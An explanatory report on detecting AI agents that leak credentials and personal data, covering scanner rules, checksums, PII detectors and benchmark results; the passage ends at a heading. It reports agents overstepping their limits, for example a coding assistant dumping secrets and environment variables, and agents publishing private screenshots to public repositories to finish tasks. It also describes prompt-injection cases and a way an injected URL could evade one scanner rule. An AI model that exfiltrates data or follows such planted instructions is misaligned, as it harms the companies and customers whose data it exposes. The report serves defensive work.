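# Detecting data exfiltration by AI agents from sensitive patterns in their outputs

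## How AI agents come to leak data

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a browser, a command line, an email account or another program's interface (API). Companies give agents passwords, customer files and source code because the work requires them, but agents can also send this data where it should not go. Security teams try to catch this by scanning the agent's output text for strings that look like passwords, access keys or personal details. How well this works depends a good deal on how the data gets out.

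In November 2026, the security vendor NordLayer described a case in which a quality-assurance engineer told an AI coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to an access token for GitLab, a code-hosting service. The token was in a configuration file with production passwords, a token for the internal human resources system and the login for a business intelligence service. According to TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'*, the assistant read the entire file in ten separate sessions over three weeks, each time sending the contents to an outside AI service. When a fresh copy of the project lacked the file, the assistant listed every environment variable on the computer (settings that running programs can read, often including passwords), which exposed more credentials. It then wrote "I leaked secrets into this session's tool output" and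 recommended replacing the exposed credentials.

The outside service was probably the one running the assistant's model. If so, everything the assistant opened left the company in normal use. NordLayer found the case with a product it sells for monitoring AI tools, so the case is good evidence of how such leaks happen, but not of how often.

### What counts as a leak

A credential is a string that grants access, such as an API key, a password or a token. Most are what *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) calls bearer secrets, meaning that whoever holds the string can use it from any machine for anything it permits. In an intrusion that Microsoft disclosed in early November 2026, an attacker's AI agent searched public code on GitHub, found an application's secret and signed in with it. Five minutes after the search began, the agent was pulling data out of the victim's key store, according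 to *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (Help Net Security, 2026). A personal identifier is a string that singles out a person, such as a passport number, a phone number or an email address. It doesn't grant access by itself, but nobody can cancel a leaked date of birth the way an administrator can cancel a leaked key.

Exfiltration is the movement of protected data to a recipient who is not entitled to it, whether or not anyone intended it. Sending the same data can therefore be legitimate or exfiltration, depending on who receives it. Larkfield Travel, an invented travel agency, is the worked example from here on. Its agents answer customers, book flights and charge cards, so they hold an API key for the payment provider and the passport details of travellers. An agent must send the API key to the payment provider to charge a card, so that disclosure is authorised. The agent exfiltrates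 the key if it pastes it, unchanged, into a reply to a customer who asks why a payment failed.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, count a credential as leaked when it reaches any recipient or channel that the software neither declares nor needs for its stated job. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes between an agent's failure to recognise data that is sensitive anywhere, such as a password, and its failure to notice that data acceptable elsewhere is wrong for a particular audience. A scanner that looks only at the string may catch the first kind of failure, but to catch the second it also needs information about where the message is going.

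### Mistakes, hostile instructions and goals

Many leaks are mistakes, often made by programmers. Chen and colleagues studied agent skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and code that teach an agent a particular job. They sampled 17,022 skills from a public marketplace, searched them for credential handling, and ran the suspicious ones in a sealed environment stocked with fake credentials. They confirmed leaks in 520, of which 437 were due to developers' negligence and 83 were malicious. The most common flaw, at 73.5% of the issues they classed as vulnerabilities, was debug logging, in which a developer has the program print a key to the screen while testing and forgets to remove the line. This does limited harm in ordinary software, but agent frameworks feed printed output back to the model as text, so anyone who talks to the agent can then ask for the key.

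Models also leak data by mistake. LeadDev's *Frontier AI models haemorrhage sensitive data* (2026) describes a study in which leading models broke the rules on sensitive data in up to 51% of cases, apparently because they could not tell data useful for a task from data that did not belong in the answer. GitGuardian (2026), which sells secret scanners, found secrets in 3.2% of the code submissions that developers made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, compared with a baseline of 1.5%. Developers who use coding agents may well differ from others in experience or in the kind of project they work on, so the gap does not isolate the agent's effect.

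Attackers can also make an agent leak data by giving it hostile instructions. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in that material, for instance in a web page or an email, so that the agent follows them as if they came from its owner.

*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025), a paper on the standard through which many agents connect to outside tools, gives the example of a support ticket. The customer writes that, to debug the problem, the agent needs to collect all the logs it can reach, compress them and upload them to a certain address. The agent may treat this as part of its job. The attack requires an agent that can access private data, reads text from strangers and can send data out, a combination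 known as the "lethal trifecta". Larkfield's agents meet all three conditions, and a travel agency probably could not run them otherwise.

Such attacks have happened outside the laboratory. Ganesan lists a 2025 incident in which a malicious issue (a bug report) on a public GitHub repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* describes a 2026 survey of security and engineering staff at large US firms by the password-management company 1Password. In it, 47% of the developers said they had seen an agent take an unintended action after following instructions buried in a page, document, email or tool output. The attacker can also be the supplier of a tool. Errico and colleagues report that in September 2025 somebody altered an unofficial connector for the email service Postmark so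 that it silently copied every message to an attacker. A scanner reading the agents' emails would have found nothing wrong, because the emails themselves were normal.

Agents also leak data when doing so helps them finish a task. GitHub accepts image uploads for a proposed code change only through the browser, while coding agents work from the command line. When developers asked agents for proof that a fix to a user interface worked, some agents posted screenshots to public repositories. The research firm Glow Labs found more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations, including customer billing records, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (2026). Glow Labs reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code on a toy version of Minesweeper. The agent could not attach its screenshots from a private repository,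 reasoned that they had to be hosted elsewhere, and created a new public repository for them.

The agents published the pictures deliberately, with no attacker involved. Errico and colleagues describe the helpful agent in such cases as an inadvertent adversary, and they stress that each step is a valid use of a permitted tool. These cases can be hard to separate from plain mistakes. NordLayer's assistant, which collected every environment variable when its file was missing, arguably fits both categories. An agent pursuing a goal that nobody had given it would also belong here. It would have a reason to disguise what it sent, which the screenshot agents made no effort to do.

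The cause of a leak affects what the leaked string looks like, and therefore how easy it is to detect. An agent that leaks by accident usually sends the secret unaltered, which is the easiest case for a scanner, but an attacker can tell the agent to encode the secret first. A screenshot contains no text to scan until another program extracts it from the image.

### Where the text goes

An output channel is any route by which text leaves the agent. At Larkfield the channels would be roughly these:

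- the reply to a customer or an employee;
- tool arguments, meaning whatever the agent passes to a tool: a web search, a database query, the fields of an airline's booking form, the body of an email;
- messages to other agents, for example from the agent that talks to customers to the one that issues refunds;
- files, including the notes an agent keeps for later sessions and any code it saves;
- logs, in which the surrounding software records what the agent did and sometimes its written reasoning.

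The reply is the leak channel people tend to think of, and it may well be the best guarded. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, notes that a database query reveals which records the agent was looking for, and that an error message can reveal how a company organises its data even if no records are returned. In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a case that could happen at Larkfield. A travel agent books a flight, the payment goes through and the customer is satisfied, but the logging system stores the full request, including the card number and security code, in plain text. Tests on the *AgentLeak* (2026) benchmark also found secrets in tool inputs and logs when the reply contained none.

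An AI agent can leak data by saving it to a file that a developer later publishes unintentionally. When a developer lets Claude Code run a command without asking again, the program saves the exact command, including any password in it, to a settings file in the project folder. The security company Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in public copies of such files, according to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub*.

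Many agents have access to data they could leak. In the 1Password survey of 1,000 people, 71% said their agents could reach sensitive information, and at about four in ten organisations agents reached data without approval. 1Password has an interest in such numbers because it is building a product to control agents' credentials, but the reason for them is fairly clear. Agents often run on the account of the employee who set them up, so an agent that a sales manager builds can open whatever the manager can, according to customer data from the software company Nudge Security reported in Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (2026). Agents also tend to keep their access after the job is done. In a survey by Delinea, another vendor, 42% of IT and security leaders had no automatic way to remove an agent's access at the end of a session,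 according to Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (2026).

### Data-loss prevention, and how to score it

Data-loss prevention (DLP) tools inspect data in motion and report, redact or block what should not leave an organisation. Companies bought them to catch leaks by employees. The software ran on laptops, mail servers and internet gateways, where it checked emails, uploads and copies to USB sticks for items such as card numbers or documents marked confidential. If a clerk attached a customer spreadsheet to a private email, the tool could hold the message, prompt the clerk for a reason or notify the security team. This worked tolerably well because a clerk has a limited number of ways to send data out, works at human speed and is named in the records.

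Data loss prevention (DLP) tools are poorly suited to AI agents. Nudge Security notes that much of agents' data moves directly between cloud services without crossing the company's network, where DLP tools would detect it, and that agents' actions are logged under the employee's name. In a survey commissioned by the security firm BlackFog, 56% of 400 IT security decision-makers said that autonomous agents fell outside their existing controls, according to LBC's *Sensitive data exposed through workplace AI*. Errico and colleagues, who work for security companies, propose moving DLP into the agent's own data flow. A checkpoint between the agent and its tools would scan data passing in each direction, then redact it, block it, or let it through and alert someone.

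Whether such a checkpoint is any good comes down to counting. Suppose a tester feeds a scanner 100 messages that each contain one real secret and 10,000 harmless ones, with these results:

| | Scanner reports it | Scanner stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with a secret | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless messages | 4 | 9,996 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of real secrets that the scanner reports, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it reports, here 4 out of 10,000, or 0.04%. Precision is the share of its reports that are right, here 90 out of 94, or about 96%.

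Larkfield's agents send 10,000 outbound messages a day, and a scanner with that false-positive rate would flag 4 harmless ones a day. One message in 100,000 contains a real leak, so a leak occurs about once every ten days. In those ten days the scanner produces 40 false reports and at most one correct one, so its precision cannot exceed 1 in 41, or about 2.4%. Its precision was higher in the test because about one message in a hundred there contained a secret. A buyer therefore can't learn much from a vendor's precision figure without knowing the mix of messages behind it.

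This monitoring uses three signals. Pattern matching detects credentials and identifiers with known formats, such as Amazon cloud access keys that start with AKIA. String entropy measures how varied a string's characters are. It helps detect encoded data and random-looking keys with no known format, but it also flags a fair number of harmless strings, such as computer-generated file names. Both methods can miss a password made of ordinary words, and Apiiro found that two common scanners missed most such passwords in command lines. The match rate is the number of reports per day or per thousand messages, whether or not each report is right, and it helps detect changes. Larkfield normally gets four reports a day, so fifteen should be investigated even if each of the fifteen messages seemed harmless to the person who read it.

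## Recognising credentials by pattern

Many credentials are easy to recognise because the companies that issue them use a fixed format. Larkfield sends its booking confirmations through SendGrid, an email delivery service, and a SendGrid key always starts with "SG." and is always the same length. A scanner can search the agent's output for that format using a regular expression, a pattern that describes a set of strings, and report any text that matches.

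### Building a rule

A rule for SendGrid keys starts with the fixed prefix `SG\.`, where the backslash makes the regular expression match an actual dot instead of any character. The prefix alone would be a poor rule because it also matches the end of "MSG." and plenty of other harmless text.

The rule therefore specifies which characters may follow. `[A-Za-z0-9_-]` means one letter, digit, underscore or hyphen, which gives 64 possibilities. A number in curly brackets sets the length, so `[A-Za-z0-9_-]{22}` means exactly 22 such characters. A SendGrid key has 22 of them after the prefix, then another dot, then 43 more, for a total of 69 characters including the prefix. Ordinary text almost never matches this pattern by accident.

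The rule also needs a boundary at each end, so that it does not pick a key-sized piece out of a longer string. Rule writers commonly use `\b`, which matches the point where a word character (a letter, digit or underscore) meets anything else, such as a space or a quotation mark. The finished rule is:

```
\bSG\.[A-Za-z0-9_-]{22}\.[A-Za-z0-9_-]{43}\b
```

This tests only the format, so the rule matches a key that SendGrid cancelled last year, or an invented key in a tutorial, as well as the key Larkfield uses today. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak, Cox and colleagues, 2023) describes a rule for keys from the payment company Stripe that accepted a dummy made of the usual prefix and a row of ones.

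### Keywords and live checks

Some credentials have no prefix. A key for the fitness service Strava is 40 lower-case letters and digits, but so is the identifier of every saved change in a typical code repository. To tell such strings apart, scanners require a keyword nearby. In the Strava rule that Basak and colleagues describe, the word "strava" must appear within 40 characters of the string.

Requiring a keyword near the credential helps, but these rules still make errors. TruffleHog, a popular open-source scanner, had a rule for GitLab tokens that accepted 20 to 22 characters close to the word "gitlab". It reported "add-a-file-using-the-" as a token because those words appeared in the web address of a GitLab help page. With agents, such rules also seem likely to miss real keys. A key in a configuration file usually sits next to its name, but an agent might write "Here's the value you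 asked for" and then the key, leaving no keyword for the rule to match.

A scanner can also check with the issuer whether a credential works. For Amazon cloud keys, TruffleHog sends a request that only looks up whose credentials they are, and if the request succeeds, the key is live. When Basak and colleagues turned on this kind of check, TruffleHog's precision rose from 6% to 90%, while its alerts fell from almost 100,000 to 611. The fall is hard to interpret. Their benchmark counts any genuine secret as real, presumably including many that the owners had already cancelled, and a live check should drop those. But TruffleHog also omits working secrets when it can't reach the issuer's server. Some of the remaining alerts were still wrong, including one for an example server address with the word "password" in it.

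*Secrets That Survive Everything* (Gorijala, 2026), a study of credentials on live websites, rules out live checks because each one leaves a log entry at the issuer and may set off an alarm there. That matters to penetration testers, who are part of the study's audience. It would matter less to Larkfield, which owns the keys, but the agent's message would have to wait for the check. It probably makes more sense to hold the message on a format match and use the live check to decide how urgently to replace the key.

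### Comparing outputs with known secrets

Unlike someone scanning a stranger's code, Larkfield knows its own credentials, so it can compare each output with a list of them. This method is called known-value matching. To avoid keeping a second copy of every secret in the scanner, Larkfield can store hashes instead. A hash function turns a text into a fixed-length fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and recovering a long random text from its fingerprint is impractical.

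*PRISM* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) describes a system that mainly monitors a model's word-by-word probabilities while it writes, with a check for registered secrets as a backup. The check cuts each secret into overlapping eight-character pieces and stores a hash of each. It then cuts the agent's output in the same way and looks for matching hashes. A 69-character SendGrid key gives 62 pieces. If an agent leaks only the first 34 characters, 27 pieces still match, whereas a single hash of the whole key would not match.

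An attacker who stole the hashes could plausibly recover an eight-character piece by trying every combination on rented graphics processors, since eight characters drawn from 64 allow about 281 trillion combinations. Each neighbouring piece would then take at most 64 guesses, because it shares seven characters with the one before. Larkfield can prevent this by mixing a secret into every hash and storing that secret elsewhere. Passwords made of words can also cause false alarms. If an old database password is "Larkfield2019", two of its pieces occur in every email that contains the company's name, so the check should require several consecutive matches before it reports anything.

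A known-value match also identifies the exact credential, while a format match identifies only its type. Larkfield can therefore record where each secret may go and hold any message that would send it elsewhere. For example, the payment key may go only to the payment provider. Known-value matching also detects canaries, which are fake credentials planted to expose leaks.

Each method has leaks that it can never find:

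| Method | What it cannot find |
|---|---|
| Format rule | Credentials with no fixed format, or with a format nobody has written a rule for |
| Format rule with keyword | Credentials that appear without the keyword nearby |
| Live check | Working credentials whose issuer is unreachable or offers no way to check |
| Known-value matching | Credentials missing from the list, such as a customer's password or a token the agent has just created |

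The environment variables that NordLayer's coding assistant listed may well have included an engineer's personal tokens, which no company list would include. Format rules and known-value matching also fail when an agent encodes the secret. The scanner can decode common encodings before matching, but an attacker can choose an uncommon one.

### A rule that misses one key in 64

A rule can also miss credentials it was meant to catch. Developers usually test a scanner with one or two handwritten keys per rule, almost always in quotation marks and ending in a letter or digit. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (Mishra, 2026) instead generated keys from each rule's own regular expression and varied the text around them, so any miss was a failure on a string the rule was written to match.

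The main scanner in the study was GitHub Autopilot, which has 43 rules. Mishra excluded seven that look for larger structures, such as the header of a private key, and twelve that need a keyword, then tested the remaining 24. The test placed keys in 12 contexts, with 120 samples for each combination of rule and context. Ten contexts changed only the key's surroundings, such as a configuration file, a list or a web address. The other two forced the key to end in an underscore or a hyphen.

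In each of the ten contexts that changed only the key's surroundings, the correct rule fired on at least 99.76% of the keys. It fired on every key ending in an underscore, but on only 52.33% of keys ending in a hyphen. The hyphen figure is an average over the five rules, out of 24, that allow a final hyphen, and all five missed some keys.

The cause is the `\b` at the end of the rule, which requires a word boundary. Hyphens, quotation marks and spaces are all non-word characters, so there is no boundary between a key's final hyphen and a quotation mark after it, and the match fails. The rules for SendGrid and Google Cloud keys require an exact length, so they missed every such key. The other three rules set only a minimum length, so the matching software can retry with one character fewer and stop before the hyphen. They fired on 84% to 89% of the keys, but reported each one without its last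 character. A live check on a shortened key would presumably fail, so a scanner that reports only verified keys could discard a real leak.

If SendGrid picks the last character of each key at random from the 64 permitted ones, 1 key in 64 ends in a hyphen, and Autopilot misses it without any warning. Autopilot's format rule also misses 1 in 64 Google Cloud keys, but its entropy fallback catches those at a lower severity. The miss rate for Google's login tokens is about 1 in 591, because the rule can usually still match by dropping a character.

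One common type of JSON Web Token, a string that proves a user has logged in, never ends in a hyphen. The token ends with a 256-bit signature in which each character encodes six bits, so the first 42 characters hold 252 bits and the last one holds the remaining four. Only 16 characters can therefore come last, and the hyphen isn't one of them.

Larkfield has only one SendGrid key, so 1 in 64 is the chance that this key is affected, not the share of its leaks that the scanner misses. If the key ends in a hyphen, the scanner will miss nearly every leak of it; otherwise, this fault won't affect Larkfield. Somebody can look at the key's last character to find out which is true.

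Mishra fixed all five rules by replacing the final `\b` with a condition that the next character must not be a letter, digit or underscore. An earlier attempt had also prohibited a hyphen after the key. This seemed just as sensible, but it made the SendGrid and Google Cloud rules miss keys they had previously caught, which Mishra discovered only by testing the repair.

The same tests exposed a different fault in version 8.21.2 of Gitleaks, another widely used open-source scanner. For six of the nine credential types it detected, Gitleaks required one of a few characters after the key, such as a space, a quotation mark or a semicolon. It missed the key when a comma, a closing bracket or an ampersand followed. Missing keys followed by an ampersand is worrying for agents because an attacker can instruct an agent to open a web address that contains a stolen key, and would only need to add another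 parameter, which starts with an ampersand, after the key to evade this rule.

TruffleHog handled boundaries correctly, but it recognised only six of ten credential types in the basic test. It reported an Amazon access key only when the same file contained the matching secret key. This is reasonable because an attacker needs both, but an agent might send them in separate messages.

### Why the study does not rank the scanners

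Mishra also compared the three scanners on 400 generated credentials and on 292,527 lines of real code from four open-source projects, one of them Autopilot itself:

| Scanner | Recall on generated credentials | False positives in real code | Same, without Autopilot's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Autopilot | 100% | 10 | 10 |
| Gitleaks | 80% or 90%, depending on how Mishra built the keys | 61 | 12 |
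| TruffleHog, without live checks | 60% | 68 | 27 |

Each scanner found either all 40 credentials of a type or none of them, so the recall figures compare the scanners on ten types, not on 400 credentials. The widest gap was between Autopilot and TruffleHog. Autopilot found every type that TruffleHog found, plus four more. If two scanners were equally good, four differences would all favour the same scanner 12.5% of the time (2 × ½⁴), so none of the differences in recall is statistically significant.

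The false-positive figures, and the scanners' ranking on them, also depend on the test material. Autopilot's own code is full of credential-like test strings, which Autopilot is designed to skip and the other scanners are not. Six of Autopilot's ten false reports came from a single documentation template, a database address with placeholders for the username and password. On a separate set of harmless strings, Autopilot produced 17 false reports and the others produced none.

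Mishra wrote and maintains GitHub Autopilot, and the raw figures favour it. But Mishra discloses this interest and declines to rank the tools, and the study's most prominent finding is a fault in Autopilot.

### Tests on repositories and live websites

Most evidence about scanners comes from source code. In 2023, Basak and colleagues ran nine tools on 818 public repositories containing 15,084 real secrets, many of them copies of the same 4,457. The table gives five of the tools, with recall as the share of distinct secrets that each tool found somewhere in the right repository:

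| Tool | Alerts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Secret Scanner | 1,721 | 75% | 36% |
| Gitleaks | 45,932 | 46% | 88% |
| Commercial X (an unnamed product) | 86,607 | 25% | 48% |
| TruffleHog | 90,982 | 6% | 52% |
| SpectralOps | 1,547,994 | under 1% | 67% |

These figures are now mainly of historical interest, since the tools have changed. They probably overstated Gitleaks's performance even at the time, because the benchmark's creators had used Gitleaks and TruffleHog to find the secrets in it. But the causes of the errors still look familiar. The researchers read 50 false alerts from each tool and attributed them to overly general regular expressions, poor use of entropy and missing filters. One tool, Whispers, treated any string ending in "key" or "token" as a credential, so it reported "testkey" and missed real keys where the word came first, as in `api_key="..."`. Tools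 missed other secrets because they skipped certain file types or had no rule for the service.

A repository scan cannot find a credential that a company's build system adds later. Gorijala searched for such credentials in the content that about 2,000 web applications at one organisation sent to visitors' browsers, and found live credentials in 113 of the applications. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and a human analyst compiled a list of 194 distinct credentials from the applications' JavaScript, and Gorijala tested nine scanners against it. TruffleHog found 71 (36.6%) and made 8 false reports. SecretFinder found 63 but made 1,402 false reports because its general rules matched the random-looking names that build tools give to files and page elements. SecretSifter, Gorijala's own tool, found 151 (77.8%) and made 24 false reports.

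Gorijala added six rules to TruffleHog for credential types that were common in the collection, and its recall on a subset of 129 credentials rose from 7.0% to 49.6%. Much of a scanner's performance evidently depends on having rules for the types of credential it is scanning for. The most common type in the collection was a key for Microsoft's API gateway, which is 32 hexadecimal characters with no prefix, and most of the scanners found none of these keys.

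Gorijala reports that 27 of the 194 credentials (13.9%) were missed by all nine scanners. That leaves at most 167 for any one scanner to have found, but in the study's breakdown by type, SecretSifter's total is 189. Gorijala attributes the excess to credentials that carry two type labels, but the sizes of the types add up to exactly 194, which suggests that no credential was counted twice. The recall figures may therefore be less exact than they look.

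*SecretSifter* (Gorijala, 2026) describes the tool itself, which reads web traffic as it passes. The tool has 134 rules for fixed formats and 52 that require a keyword, and it can also recover credentials that a website has encrypted with a key stored alongside them. On 198 values from one organisation's applications, it reached 79.8% recall and 86.8% precision. Forty of those values are identifiers that aren't secret by themselves. The paper reports the same 71 finds for TruffleHog as the JavaScript study, but attributes them to TruffleHog's default settings, without the six extra rules.

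Gorijala acknowledges that he already knew which credentials the organisation used when he developed several of SecretSifter's rules. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the tool would work elsewhere. They are more relevant to a company like Larkfield, which also knows what credentials it uses and can write rules for them.

### What carries over to agents

An agent's output mixes prose, code, logs and tool arguments. Rules for fixed formats should carry over best, since a SendGrid key consists of the same 69 characters in an email as in a program. But the text around the key changes. In prose, a key can come at the end of a sentence, and the faulty Gitleaks rules don't accept a full stop after a key. They should therefore miss it, although Mishra did not test the full stop.

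*Secret Leak Detection in Software Issue Reports using LLMs* (Ahmed, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a measurement on mixed text. GitHub issue reports combine prose with code, commands and logs, much as a coding agent's messages do. The researchers applied 761 regular expressions written for source code, removed matches with known harmless formats, and judged the remaining 54,148 candidates by hand. Only 5,881 (11%) were real secrets. The researchers had searched for reports containing words such as "key" and "token", so the share would probably be lower in ordinary messages. The study doesn't measure how many secrets the expressions missed, because it covered only strings that they had matched.

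Ahmed and colleagues then trained language models to classify each candidate using the surrounding text. The best model achieved an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 94.5%. On 178 other repositories, the score was 81.6%. A second stage like this could spare Larkfield's staff many false alarms, but it can't catch credentials that the expressions miss.

Log files are harder to generalise about. *SDLog* (2025) tested published regular expressions for finding sensitive items in software logs. For IP addresses alone (the numbers that identify computers on a network), precision ranged from 11.4% to 92.1%, depending on the expression. IP addresses aren't credentials, but a company that copies a rule from another project should expect its precision to be similarly hard to predict.

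Tests designed for AI systems don't fill the gap. OpenAI (2026) tested how well its Privacy Filter, a model that marks sensitive text, finds credentials in code files. Chen and colleagues note that existing detectors do not cover the written instructions and printed output where agent skills can expose credentials.

Tapwal and colleagues did test agents, comparing ten defences on 2,000 tasks meant to provoke leaks from a chain of four agents. Without a defence, the chain leaked a secret in 71.2% of the tasks. Their own system prevented every leak, while the next best defence allowed leaks in 15.0% of the tasks. They also argue that scanners such as TruffleHog need "substantial recalibration" before being used on generated text. However, because the tasks were built to provoke leaks, the results give little indication of how often a scanner would interrupt normal work at Larkfield.

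There appears to be no published measurement of how well pattern scanners perform on the everyday output of working agents, with separate figures for replies, tool arguments and logs. Larkfield could make its own by adapting Mishra's method. It would generate fake keys from each rule and insert them into a sample of its agents' past messages where an agent might plausibly put them, such as at the end of a sentence, in a table or in a web address. Scanning these messages would measure the scanner's recall for each channel, and scanning the same messages without the fake keys would measure its false-positive rate. This would take very little computing time, as Mishra's tests of 24 rules took less than 20 seconds.

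## Recognising personal identifiers

Personal identifiers are rarely as distinctive as a SendGrid key. Many are short runs of digits with no issuer's prefix, so a passport number can look like an order number. Formats also differ by country. In *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection*, Rajgarhia, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a detector of personally identifiable information (PII) for 13 combinations of language and country. They needed separate rules for India's Aadhaar number and Belgium's social security number, and a single string of digits could fit several rules. Short numbers also caused false alarms. For example, a rule for ages matches the 24 in "24 Lincoln Avenue".

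Names have no fixed format. Checking text against a list of names doesn't help much, because Mark and Will are also ordinary words, and in a travel agency's text Paris, Florence and Sydney are usually destinations.

Larkfield could compare outputs with its customer database, as it does with its own credentials. This should work well for passport numbers, but less well for names, because some customers have the same name as another customer or a hotel. Customer data also appears routinely in legitimate messages, whereas the payment key should only be sent to one destination.

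### The Luhn checksum

Some identifiers contain a built-in test. The last digit of a payment card number carries no information about the account and serves only to catch errors, according to the University of New Brunswick's *Secrets of the LUHN-10 Algorithm*. The Luhn checksum works like this:

1. Starting from the right, leave the last digit alone, double the next one, leave the next alone, and so on.
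2. If doubling gives a number above 9, subtract 9.
3. Add up the results. The number passes if the total is a multiple of 10.

For 4111 1111 1111 1111, a card number that payment companies use for testing, the calculation is:

```
Digit:       4 1 1 1  1 1 1 1  1 1 1 1  1 1 1 1
Counted as:  8 1 2 1  2 1 2 1  2 1 2 1  2 1 2 1
```

The doubled digits add up to 8 + (7 × 2) = 22, and the other eight digits add up to 8. The total is 30, so the number passes. If somebody mistypes the last digit as a 2, the total is 31 and the number fails.

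Adding up the digits would also catch a single wrong digit, but *luhn checksum* (2023) points out that it would miss two digits in the wrong order, since the sum stays the same. Doubling every other digit fixes this in all cases except one, which Scientific American gives as swapping 09 and 90. Doubling 9 gives 18, which the subtraction turns back into 9, and doubling 0 gives 0, so both orders add 9 to the total.

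The checksum is good at catching typing errors, but it is a weak test of whether a number is a card number. For any first 15 digits, exactly one of the ten possible last digits makes the total a multiple of 10, so a random string of digits passes one time in ten. Suppose 2,000 of Larkfield's daily messages contain a 16-digit booking reference. A rule that flags any 16 digits would flag all 2,000. Adding the checksum would still leave about 200 false reports a day, compared with the four that Larkfield's scanner currently produces.

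A valid checksum also doesn't prove that a card exists. The test number passes, and anyone can make up 15 digits and calculate the sixteenth. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, a Cisco study (Hsu and Berlin, 2026), gives "Your order number is 4111 1111 1111 1111" as an example of text a detector should not flag.

A failed checksum doesn't prove a number is harmless. A customer may have mistyped one digit of a real card, and the last four digits of a card have no checksum to test. Hsu and Berlin therefore have their detector report anything the text presents as a card number, and leave the checksum to a later step.

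### Rules with context words

Presidio, a free toolkit from Microsoft, is the best-known rule-based detector. Each of its recognisers looks for one type of identifier and returns the type, the position in the text and a confidence score. The user sets the minimum score for a match. A recogniser may use a regular expression, sometimes with a checksum. Nearby context words such as "passport" can confirm an ambiguous match, much as keywords do for credentials. To find names, Presidio uses a small trained model from spaCy, a language-processing library, so it is not purely rule-based.

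Stantchev (2026), in *Hardening x402*, tested Presidio on text that agents send to other programs. Agents can pay for online resources through a protocol called x402, and each payment request carries a web address, a description and a reason, any of which may contain personal data. Stantchev generated 2,000 such requests containing 875 identifiers. Recall was as follows:

| Identifier | Rules only | Rules plus spaCy |
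|---|---|---|
| Email addresses, card numbers, bank account numbers, US social security numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Phone numbers | 78.1% | 96.9% |
| Names | 0% | 55.1% |

The spaCy model uses grammar and capital letters to recognise names, so it can find one in "Medical records for John Smith". Agents' tool arguments contain a lot of text without these cues, such as the web address `/records/john-smith/summary`, where the model misses the name.

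Stantchev drew the identifiers from small pools and wrote most of them in standard formats, so the perfect scores deserve some caution. But they show that rules can work very well on identifiers with a fixed format.

### Models that tag spans of text

OpenAI's Privacy Filter splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a probability for each of 33 tags. One tag means "nothing sensitive". Each of the other 32 combines one of eight categories, such as private person, private address or secret, with one of four positions, which show whether the token begins an item, continues it, ends it or is the whole item. A second step chooses the most plausible sequence of tags for the whole text and excludes impossible sequences, such as one in which an item ends without having begun. In "Ben Morgan lives at 12 3rd St.", the model marks a person and an address.

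Users can adjust the second step to favour recall or precision, but they cannot change what the categories mean without retraining the model. OpenAI defines most of the categories narrowly. For example, a private phone number is one associated with a private person, so the model should ignore the hotel phone numbers in Larkfield's itineraries. The categories are also coarse. When testing the model, OpenAI counted both passport numbers and card numbers as account numbers, so Larkfield would need another check to tell which had leaked.

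GLiNER, a family of models from several developers, takes category names as input along with the text, so Larkfield could start with "passport number" and later add "frequent flyer number" without retraining. The usual versions reprocess the list of categories with every message, so a longer or more detailed list makes them slower.

Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, ran OpenAI's model on 32 test datasets. The model's average F1 score was 0.78 for email addresses and 0.76 for phone numbers, but only 0.49 for postal addresses and 0.40 for names. The score for names may be too low for Larkfield. Names average 0.57 across the five datasets that Uppala breaks down by type, so the 0.40 presumably includes the tests on general text in 12 languages, where the model did badly, scoring 0.04 on names in Persian and 0.03 in Ukrainian.

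On a set of English customer-support messages, the closest match to Larkfield's work, the model found 84.1% of the personal data, but only 46.2% of its reports were correct. Some of the incorrect reports may have been partly right, because Uppala counted a report as correct only if it covered exactly the right characters.

Uppala also found that an older model, XLM-RoBERTa, overtook Privacy Filter after training on 100 to 1,000 labelled examples, depending on the kind of text. A company could label that many of its own messages in a few days. However, Uppala scored XLM-RoBERTa more leniently, accepting any detection that overlapped the right characters, so it may need more examples than this to overtake Privacy Filter.

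### General language models as detectors

A company can also ask a general language model to list all the personal data in a message. This needs no training, and the model can use the meaning of the text. On synthetic medical consultations, Uppala found that GPT-4o had a recall of 94.9%, compared with 81.8% for Privacy Filter. On the customer-support messages, GPT-4o did worse than Privacy Filter, with an F1 score of 0.42 compared with 0.60. GPT-4o returned strings without their positions, and Uppala suggests that it often got the exact boundaries wrong.

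Rajgarhia and colleagues combined the two approaches, using regular expressions to find identifiers with a fixed format and GPT-4o to find names, addresses, usernames and passwords. When several rules matched the same string, GPT-4o chose between them from the surrounding text. It also checked whether short numbers really were ages or card security codes. The combination had a recall of 60.5%, compared with 43.7% for GPT-4o alone and 36.2% for ordinary name-tagging models. The last comparison is rather unfair, since the tagging models could recognise only a few of the more than 300 types of data the researchers were looking for.

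General models are slower and more expensive than rules. If an outside company runs the model, checking a message for personal data means sending that data to the company. A detector that is a language model may also read text written by an attacker, who could conceivably aim a prompt injection at the detector as well as the agent.

### REDACT and PIIBench

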